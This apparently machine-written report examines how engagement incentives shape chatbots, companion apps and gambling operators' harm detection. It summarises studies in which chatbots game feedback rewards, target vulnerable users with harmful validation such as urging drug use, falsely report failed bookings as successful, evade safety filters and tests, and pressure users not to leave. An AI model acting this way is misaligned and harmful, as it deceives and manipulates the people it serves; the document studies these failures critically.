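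The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers measure success. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so the aggressive version learned to end chats for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta presumably did not want shorter conversations, so the company's interests affect the model only through what the company chooses to reward.

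### Chai's tests of conversation length and retention

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, aimed directly at engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a tiny model by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull.

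Chai's researchers labelled answers based on user behaviour, without needing anyone to rate them. An answer counted as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards or did not press the button that asks for a different answer. The researchers trained reward models on millions of these labels. They left the chatbot unchanged, but had it write four answers to each message and showed the user only the one the reward models scored highest. This increased the average length of conversations by up to 70%.

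The researchers then followed new users for 30 days and compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so a 30.3% gain means about 13 users stayed for every 10 who would have stayed anyway. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. A company's choice between pursuing longer conversations and pursuing retention can therefore change the answers its users see.

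Irvine and colleagues described retention as the measure companies often aim to optimise, and they judged their chatbots by engagement throughout. Neither these measures nor OpenAI's target for daily users distinguished contented users from compulsive ones.

### Targeted manipulation in simulated therapy

Averages like Meta's and Chai's can hide what happens to a vulnerable minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that minority in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used a second language model to simulate the users.

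In the therapy setting, each simulated user had a profile, much like a chatbot's notes from earlier sessions, and a problem such as gambling, drinking or drug use. The second model rated the chatbot's answer from 1 to 10 as that user would. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of answers as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, collected ratings for the new version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

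At first, every simulated user wanted approval for a harmful habit. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, despite its earlier safety training.

The researchers then tested a more realistic population, in which most users preferred sound advice and only a minority rewarded the chatbot for validating harmful wishes. The profiles of this minority described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

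One test used a version of the chatbot trained with 10% susceptible users. In the test, a character called Pedro, three days off methamphetamine, says he is exhausted, fears losing his job and has some of the drug left in his car. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him that he needed "a small hit" to get through the week. The researchers then changed only his character traits, making him willing to look at how his addiction affected his family. The same chatbot congratulated him on his three days, challenged his belief that he needed the drug, and suggested exercise or meditation.

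The researchers had instructed the model to write out its reasoning before answering. For the dependent version of Pedro, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", although training had rewarded it only for his rating of a single answer. This is weak evidence that the model had retention as a goal, because the instructions repeatedly asked for its motives and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The difference between the two answers is much better evidence of targeting.

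The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one variation, half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another, the opening messages and profiles were identical, so the chatbot could learn about the user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

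### Why 2% of users can be enough

An invented example shows why training can produce a strategy that works on so few people. Suppose 70% of ratings for an honest answer are positive, whether or not the user is vulnerable. Harmful validation gets 90% positive ratings from the 2% of users who are vulnerable, but only 40% from the rest.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the other 98% | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Average approval |
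|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Validates everyone | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.410 |
| Validates only the vulnerable | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.704 |

Validating every user would badly hurt the business, and the company would notice at once. Validating only vulnerable users would earn slightly higher ratings than answering honestly, but an A/B test would need about 200,000 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among a million users, 20,000 would get harmful answers.

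Training can still produce this strategy because it adjusts the model's answers to each kind of conversation. In conversations with vulnerable users, the gap in approval is 0.20, and about 60 ratings of each kind of answer would usually be enough to detect it.

The strategy also depends on recognising who is vulnerable. With these figures, validation earns more approval than honesty only if the user is more than 60% likely to be vulnerable. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations has far more evidence for judging this than one that sees a single message.

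### Attempted fixes

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly declined, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

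In a separate setting, the chatbot was supposed to help people book flights and events, but its booking tool always failed. Training on user ratings taught it to falsely tell users that their bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped doing this and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Standard safety tests also missed the problem. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the researchers' most harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the models' scores on these tests but did not make them much safer in therapy conversations.

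An AI judge could recognise the more blatant harm if it saw conversations like those used in training. But the company holds those conversations, so an outside tester who does not know which users to imitate could easily miss the harm. A company would have to search its own data to find targeted harm, and it might then have to give up some of the user approval it had gained.

### Whether real people reward harmful answers

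Williams and colleagues told their susceptible simulated users to reward validation, so their experiment cannot show that real people do so. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

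The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

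A company that optimised for either measure would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot. But participants reported only what they intended to do. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of being criticised. All the participants lived in the United States, and most of the conflicts were fairly minor, so the study provides little evidence about people in crisis.

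In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the lead researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases of the most common type, the distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

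In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Rewarding these qualities may therefore not be enough to prevent risky answers.

Users who give ratings are not typical, and some may want to delegate decisions. But users give ratings before they experience the consequences. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

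A company can also encourage sycophancy without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to sound warmer. Their instructions for producing warmer answers were to validate the user's feelings, write as if to a trusted friend, and leave every fact unchanged. The trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues note in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) that the effect was stronger when users disclosed vulnerability.

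Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a warmer tone did not change how much sycophantic advice swayed people. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues studied how people respond to a warm answer, while the other study looked at what a model says after training for warmth. A company that trains a model to sound caring when it offers wellbeing support would need to check that the model still disagrees with users when it should.

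### How far the results apply to real products

General flattery is the risk with the strongest evidence. The HH version of ChatGPT became more sycophantic after OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training, and Meta's chatbot became more effusive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, so outsiders could not verify them.

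There is much less evidence for targeted manipulation. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This is a reason to suspect the training, but there are too few cases to establish that it was responsible.

The share of susceptible users may be well below 2% in practice. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and many of those users would not reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as the susceptible group shrank, but a small enough group would provide too few ratings to learn from. A popular chatbot could learn from a smaller share of its users than a small one could, because even a tiny fraction of its users is many people.

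It is also uncertain whether larger models would behave the same way. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but even that is small compared with the leading chatbots of 2026. A more capable model might resist bad incentives because it understands its safety training better, but it could also recognise vulnerable people from subtler clues.

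Commercial training also combines many rewards, as Meta's did, which should limit the damage any one of them can do. Meta's moderate version changed little apart from tone, which is reassuring. But Meta broke down its results by type of conversation, and the worked example suggests that this could easily miss harm to 2% of users. A company could test for such harm by comparing its chatbot's answers to the same question from people with different histories, as the researchers did with Pedro.

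### Training on long-term wellbeing

If people rate answers too soon, a company could ask for ratings later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Training would reward results such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot carried out requests, thought a problem through with them or challenged them as a coach would, and they could always overrule it.

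In the worked example, suppose vulnerable users who rated harmful validation 0.90 at the time would rate it only 0.30 a month later, while honest advice stays at 0.70. Honest advice then earns the higher reward if the later rating counts for more than a third of the total. However, the people who were harmed may have left by then or may ignore the survey. If the vulnerable users who do reply still rate validation 0.85, it earns more than honest advice no matter how much the later rating counts.

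Retention is also a long-term measure, but it is a poor measure of wellbeing. Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and some kept using them despite worrying about dependence. One had given up on therapy because they couldn't afford even a discounted rate. People like this may return every day because they have no other source of support.

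Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell which of a chatbot's hundreds of answers improved a user's wellbeing, because wellbeing changes over weeks and for many reasons. Immediate reactions are plentiful and easy to train on, so they tend to dominate. Meta's researchers found it harder to predict retention from individual answers than to predict hearts.

Training a chatbot on a measure taken later can also teach it to manipulate users. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and did not make the chatbot much more harmful. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve. A chatbot rewarded for its users' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire could learn to persuade them that they were doing well. Information from outside the chat, such as whether someone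 had slept or kept a medical appointment, would be harder to manipulate, but collecting it would give the company even more sensitive data.

Because the proposed mode is optional, the people most drawn to validation may never turn it on. If the mode led people to talk to the chatbot less, a company that relies on advertising would have less reason to build it than one that charges a flat subscription fee.

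## Companion apps used for emotional support

Companion apps depend on attachment even more than general-purpose chatbots do, because users pay for the relationship. Many users also seek comfort from these apps. Luka promotes its app Replika as a source of emotional support. Character Technologies has marketed Character.AI as entertainment, but users have created therapist characters there and confided in them.

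### Replika and Luka's wellness app

Eugenia Kuyda began work on the chatbot that became Replika after her best friend died in 2015, and launched the app two years later. *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026) quotes her describing it as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one". The company's website describes it more cautiously, as offering "emotional support and companionship for everyday life" that should complement human relationships. The company claims more than 42 million users, which probably includes everyone who ever signed up, since Fortune (2024) reported 2 million users and 500,000 paying subscribers.

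Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) noted that users could pay to upgrade their companion to "Romantic Partner", which unlocked new topics and voice calls. Rödder suggested to Kuyda that this ties people who want intimacy more closely to the app. Kuyda agreed, "like with any big product", and saw no problem if it made them feel better. She also said only a small number of people use Replika for romance, but Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites earlier research in which about half of users did.

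*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) argues that companion apps sell continuity, because users must keep paying to keep the relationship they have built. Replika and Character.AI, for example, charge for better memory. Someone who relies on a companion for support has an obvious reason to pay for one that remembers them.

In January 2024 Luka also launched Tomo, a separate wellness app that offered more than 250 activities such as yoga and meditation, led by an AI guide, for $8 a week or $50 a year. In Axios' *AI chatbots take aim at human loneliness* (2024), Kuyda called Tomo a coach and said it did not replace a trained professional. Luka was already selling friendship through Replika and romance through Blush, another chat app. This was a direct case of the double role, but a mild one, because Luka sold Tomo as a general wellness product and not as help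 for people who overused Replika.

Luka seems to have withdrawn Tomo since then. Apple's *Luka, Inc* page listed all three apps in late 2024, with both Tomo and Replika under Health & Fitness. By August 2026, the *Luka, Inc* page on Unstar, which tracks app reviews, showed only Replika. According to NeuronFeed's *What Replika Is*, Luka now presents Replika as a wellness and emotional support product. If so, the two roles have moved closer together, because one product now offers both companionship and support.

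Italy's data protection authority fined Luka about €5 million in April 2025 over its data handling and age checks. Kuyda said the company had resolved the matter. The fine did not concern whether the app makes people dependent.

### OpenAI's debate over Replika

OpenAI's staff were worried about Replika's users in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Replika was then one of the outside developers using OpenAI's language model, and its popularity boomed during the pandemic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that signs of dependence emerged when Replika began charging for erotic messages. The company was charging for part of something that some users relied on as treatment. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing in forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

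OpenAI had not trained the model to provide therapy. When Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger had been worried about a different problem, vulnerable people trusting a chatbot. She later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

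Taking a feature away can hurt dependent users too. In 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after the change and found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health afterwards. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. A company in this position can cite its users' wellbeing, perhaps correctly, as a reason to keep a profitable feature.

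### Therapist characters on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that they or other users create. It reports more than 20 million monthly users. The basic version is free, and a paid tier called c.ai+ removes pop-up advertisements.

In *No license required*, a report for two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. The testers posed as a user who was taking antidepressants. At first the characters discouraged the user from stopping abruptly, but as the conversations went on, two agreed to supervise the user in coming off the medication and wrote personal plans for it. One of these two encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. Five conversations are too few to show how common such advice is, but the testers found it among popular characters.

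Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice, but the company has a financial reason to enforce them loosely, since removing these characters would mean losing some of its most popular conversations. It also sends emails that prompt users to continue a conversation. If the conversation was with a therapist character, the email could look like a check-in from someone who cares.

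In 2024 a wrongful death lawsuit alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he killed himself. Several states then began investigating. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states identified potential violations of privacy and consumer protection law.

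### The planned auction of users' chats

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court in Delaware that any sale would have to address Character.AI's safety and privacy problems. They had not yet objected but reserved the right to, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also warned that a buyer could reverse the limits the company had voluntarily placed on what minors could do on the app.

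The company then planned to auction the platform and its users' private chats. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Oregon's attorney general objected that the plan did not require the buyer to protect the chats.

By 26 November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale, saying Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the only disclosed bidder was formed one day before its selection. The company had scheduled the auction for 1 December.

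Bankruptcy creates a secondary interest that a company's pricing does not reveal. A company that cannot pay its creditors has to raise money from whatever it holds, and Character Technologies holds millions of people's conversations, including some about mental health and emotional struggles. All five therapist characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested claimed that their conversations were confidential, and one promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

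### How companions answer a goodbye

A chatbot's reply to a user's goodbye is a good test of whether the company's interest in engagement affects what the chatbot says, because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded to goodbyes.

Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them. The share rose above half in long conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to give an app a chance to respond before they leave.

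For the main test, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Advertisements at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
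| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast, 37.4% of replies to goodbyes were manipulative. The most common tactic, used in about a third of these, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion acted as if the user needed its permission to leave, for example by grabbing the user's arm. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

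The pattern only partly matches the apps' business models. The two apps with the highest rates carried advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Chai had also published experiments in which it selected replies to keep users writing, so training for engagement does not always produce a clingy companion. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons, which fits the idea that incentives matter. But it was also the only app of the six designed for mental health, and either difference could explain its result.

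The audit also cannot show that anyone at these companies wrote or wanted such replies. A model trained on romantic fiction may play a needy lover without instructions to do so, and on several of the apps users design the characters. But the companies can see the replies, and Flourish's result suggests that such replies are avoidable.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults to measure the effect on users. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies at random, and the person could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

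| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |

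Every tactic worked. The largest increase reported in the paper was 14-fold, but that tactic added only 82 seconds. The participants were paid and had met the companion just 15 minutes earlier, so the result may not carry over to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. De Freitas expects the tactics to work better on users who are more attached, but nobody has tested this yet.

The reasons people stayed are more troubling than how long they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect when the companion hinted at a secret, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and some offered to come back later.

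In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that wants renewals therefore has a commercial reason to remove the crudest replies, but less reason to remove hints of a secret, which kept people on the app longest and angered them least.

### Companions that resist a breakup

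Leaving a companion chatbot for good can be harder than ending a single conversation with it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats.

When one woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She said this scared her even though she knew it was not a real person. Another Character.AI user was visiting her human boyfriend when her companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person rather than with it. A student who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said its farewell "made me second-guess everything".

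Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to their users. Their interviews document the behaviour well but are weaker evidence about the design. The companion that threatened suicide, for instance, was another user's creation, based on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The company still decides whether characters, including those written by users, may respond to a breakup this way.

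The link to revenue was clearest on BIMOBIMO, an app that gives users a limited number of free messages a day. One woman's companion would get angry and block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. She said arguing used up her free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay for more".

The sample was small and included users of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers recruited some participants because of their online posts about their relationships. Not every companion discouraged human contact. When the student told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it replied that this might be good for her and that until then she always had Replika.

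### Relief from loneliness and long-term wellbeing

Experiments have found that companions can briefly relieve loneliness. De Freitas reviews studies in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up across sessions.

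This pattern matters for the conflict of interest because a subscription business benefits more from relief that people must renew every day than from lasting improvement, even if nobody planned it.

Other trials have had mixed results. In one, students who used a wellness-oriented companion app for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students who received nothing. Some of that gain may have come simply from taking part in a programme. In another trial, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the people in the human group had first met briefly face to face.

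De Freitas also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. That would be an enormous benefit if accurate. But people cannot know what they would have done without the app, and such a survey cannot include anyone who died.

The longest study of companion users, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the first survey tended to be heavier users at the second. Heavier users at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first. Heavy use at the first survey did not by itself predict lower wellbeing at the second.

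The researchers think that time with chatbots displaces time with people. Users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Less time in person was associated with lower wellbeing, but this explained only a very small difference, about 0.02 standard deviations. After accounting for time in person, the researchers found no statistically significant link between chatbot use and wellbeing.

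These are correlations and, as in the month-long ChatGPT trial, the causation could run the other way. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with wellbeing. Another problem is that 63% of the original participants dropped out, and heavier users and happier people were more likely to do so. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured but could not correct for the rest.

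A randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026) provides better evidence of a causal effect. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships, but only for some groups of people.

The short-term and long-term studies can both be right, because a companion app could make someone less lonely each evening and still leave them with fewer friends after a year.

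### The case for companion apps

Many people who use companion apps for support have few alternatives. Hengesbach and Winters, who are critical of the apps, cite an expert's estimate that the United States has about 1,600 people with anxiety or depression for every available provider. A companion app has no waiting list and can be used at night. Kuyda similarly points out that loneliness was widespread before companion apps existed.

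Users also say that the apps help them. One autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion on an app called Kindroid understood his problems with his family, and that the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health. He had also tried to leave Kindroid but could not stick to the decision. His case shows that a satisfied user may still be unable to quit. It supports the company's best argument, that the app helps people, but it also meets part of the definition of compulsive use.

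Defenders can fairly add that long hours alone are poor evidence of exploitation, since people will naturally spend a lot of time on an app that comforts them. But this defence does not apply to the manipulative goodbyes, which kept people in conversations they were not enjoying after they had said they wanted to leave.

Dmytro Klochko, who has run Replika since 2025, goes further than defending heavy use. He writes in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026) that years of research show Replika deepening human connection, and that its latest version will nudge users to contact people they know. Some users have reported deeper connection, but the evidence on whether companions add to or replace human contact is much less settled than he suggests. Luka, Replika's maker, could test the new version by measuring whether its users see more of other people. Some users might cancel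 their subscriptions if the nudges worked very well.

Kuyda opposes laws on companion apps, such as California's, and expects the industry to develop better standards with researchers. The 20 long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed opposed a ban but did not want the companies left unregulated. They recognised risks such as dependency but kept using their companions, managing the risks themselves because they saw little prospect of help from the companies.

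## Gambling operators that run their own harm detection

Online gambling operators offered help to customers in trouble long before chatbot companies did. Harm from gambling is also easier to measure than harm from chatbots, because psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder and the operator knows how much each customer has lost. Those losses are the operator's income, so it gives up revenue whenever it persuades someone to cut back. A chatbot company that earns money from every message has much the same conflict of interest.

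### How operators score customers for risk

In February 2023 Kindred Group, whose betting brands included Unibet and 32Red, described its scoring system to a committee of the British Parliament. The system combined four kinds of information:

- a behaviour score based on the DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder
- a financial score based on the customer's transactions and on data from TransUnion, a credit reference agency
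- an assessment of gambling habits, such as session length, deposit patterns, choice of game and use of safer gambling tools
- personal details such as age and location

It then placed each customer in one of four categories, from no risk to high risk. Kindred said it could adjust a customer's maximum stake in real time and that it rejected about 7% of applicants because of signs of financial risk.

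The DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder include repeated failed attempts to stop. An operator can see possible signs of these attempts, such as when a customer sets a deposit limit and soon raises it, or takes a break and returns early, though it cannot observe the customer's resolve to stop.

The same records can help an operator sell more gambling. Jakob Jonsson writes in *New research* that gambling companies usually treat the customers who have lost most as VIPs and contact them to keep them playing. The invented examples below show how a harm team and a marketing team could read the same record.

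| Record | Possible sign of harm | Possible sales opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Large losses this month | Losing more than they can afford | A candidate for VIP treatment |
| A deposit the morning after a heavy loss | Trying to win the money back | Likely to accept a deposit bonus |
| Long sessions late at night | Losing control | A good time to send an offer |
| A deposit limit set and then raised | Tried to cut back and failed | Ready to spend more |

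An operator can stop its marketing team from contacting customers it classifies as high-risk. Customers just below the threshold will still get offers, so the operator's choice of threshold also determines how much marketing income it gives up.

Kindred told Parliament that customers without bonuses can be more prone to harm than customers with them. This doesn't show that bonuses are safe, because an operator may withhold them from customers it considers risky. If it does, the customers without bonuses will appear more prone to harm even if bonuses are harmful.

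### A betting affiliate's harm-detection company

Some operators buy their detection software from specialist companies such as Mindway AI, a Danish company founded by scientists at Aarhus University. Its main product, GameScanner, combines AI with assessments by human experts. Mindway AI (2026) said in September that it screens more than 16.5 million active players a month in over 73 jurisdictions. The American operator DraftKings is one of its partners.

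Mindway's majority owner, Better Collective, also makes money from gambling. It is a sports media group that gets a significant part of its business from betting affiliation, in which bookmakers pay it for sending them customers. It bought just under 20% of Mindway in 2019. SBC News' *Better Collective purchases majority share in Mindway AI* (2021) reported that it then bought another 70% for 17 million Danish kroner, which values the whole company at about 24 million.

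Affiliates commonly earn either a fixed fee for each new customer or a share of that customer's later losses. An affiliate paid a share of losses earns less when detection software leads a customer to gamble less.

Mindway's ownership creates a conflict of interest, but that isn't evidence that its software is lenient. Mindway runs as a stand-alone company within the group and also works with regulators and governments, who have reason to want accurate detection. The operators who buy the software may put more pressure on Mindway than its owner does, since they could prefer a product that flags fewer of their best customers. A regulator could test for leniency by running the software on the past records of people who later sought help and counting how many it missed.

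### How much revenue comes from harmed gamblers

People often confuse the share of revenue from the biggest spenders with the share from people harmed by gambling. A rich customer may lose a large sum without much harm, while a much smaller loss could leave someone else unable to pay the rent.

Kindred complained to Parliament about a common claim that more than 80% of operators' revenue comes from a small group of problem gamblers. It put the share of its own revenue from high-risk players at around 3%. Few operators have published such a figure, but Kindred did so every quarter from 2021. Kindred Group's *Kindred's revenue from harmful gambling 3.3 per cent in the third quarter* gave the company's target as zero by the end of 2023.

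| Quarter | Revenue from high-risk players | Flagged customers who improved after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2020 | 4.3% | 75.7% |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3.3% | 64.9% |
| Last quarter of 2022 | 3.5% | 82.1% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 3.2% | 87.3% |

The share fell in 2021 and changed little after that. The table's most recent figure comes from Kindred Group's *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero*, which was published nine months after the deadline for reaching zero.

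Kindred calculated the share from the revenue of customers its own system rated high-risk, so the result depends on where it set the threshold for that rating. Suppose customers who score above 90 bring in 3% of an operator's revenue, and those who score between 80 and 90 bring in another 9%. The operator can report 3% by setting the threshold at 90 or 12% by setting it at 80, without any change in how its customers gamble.

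Kindred's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. It told Parliament that 97% of customers always gamble safely. If the other 3% are the high-risk players, and they bring in about 3% of revenue, they spend about as much as the average customer. That would be surprising, because heavy spenders are overrepresented among problem gamblers, as *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) points out. Kindred may have restricted these customers' spending soon after flagging them, which would be to its credit. Its system may also have missed many people who were losing heavily. Kindred argued that high-spending accounts can carry less risk than low-spending ones, but outsiders can't check this without the customer records.

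At least one of the figures Kindred gave Parliament was wrong. It reported a share of 3.3% for the last quarter of 2022, but Kindred Group's *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the third quarter 2023* later gave 3.5%. Kindred Group's *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the second quarter 2023* attributed the wrong figure to an error in handling data on customers who had excluded themselves from gambling. The error was small, but it would have been very hard for anyone outside the company to find.

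The French company FDJ UNITED has since bought Kindred. FDJ UNITED's *2025 Integrated Report* (2026) states a goal of reducing the share of revenue from high-risk players, which is easier to meet than a target of zero. The company estimates that roughly 5% of players may be at risk of harm, which would be about 1.65 million of its 33 million players. In 2025 it made more than 25,000 calls to the players most at risk, enough to reach at most 1.5% of those 1.65 million, though it also contacts players in other ways.

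Norway has better data on heavy spending, because customers of its state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, mostly gamble through registered accounts. The 10,000 customers who lost the most made up 0.5% of the total. A random sample of them had lost an average of 88,197 kroner (about €9,300) in 2016, according to *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020). The whole group therefore lost roughly 880 million kroner that year. This figure is based on account records rather than a risk score, but it doesn't show how many of the 10,000 came to harm.

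### Sky Betting and Gaming's offers to a problem gambler

In a British lawsuit, a man with a gambling problem sued Sky Betting and Gaming, which had used customer profiles to market to him. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, lost more than £45,000 with the company over almost ten years, according to Focus Gaming News' *Flutter’s Sky Betting & Gaming loses court case on customer data*. He had overcome his gambling problem by early 2019. His claim covered the company's use of his data between 2017 and 2019, and he said its targeted marketing had made him gamble and lose more.

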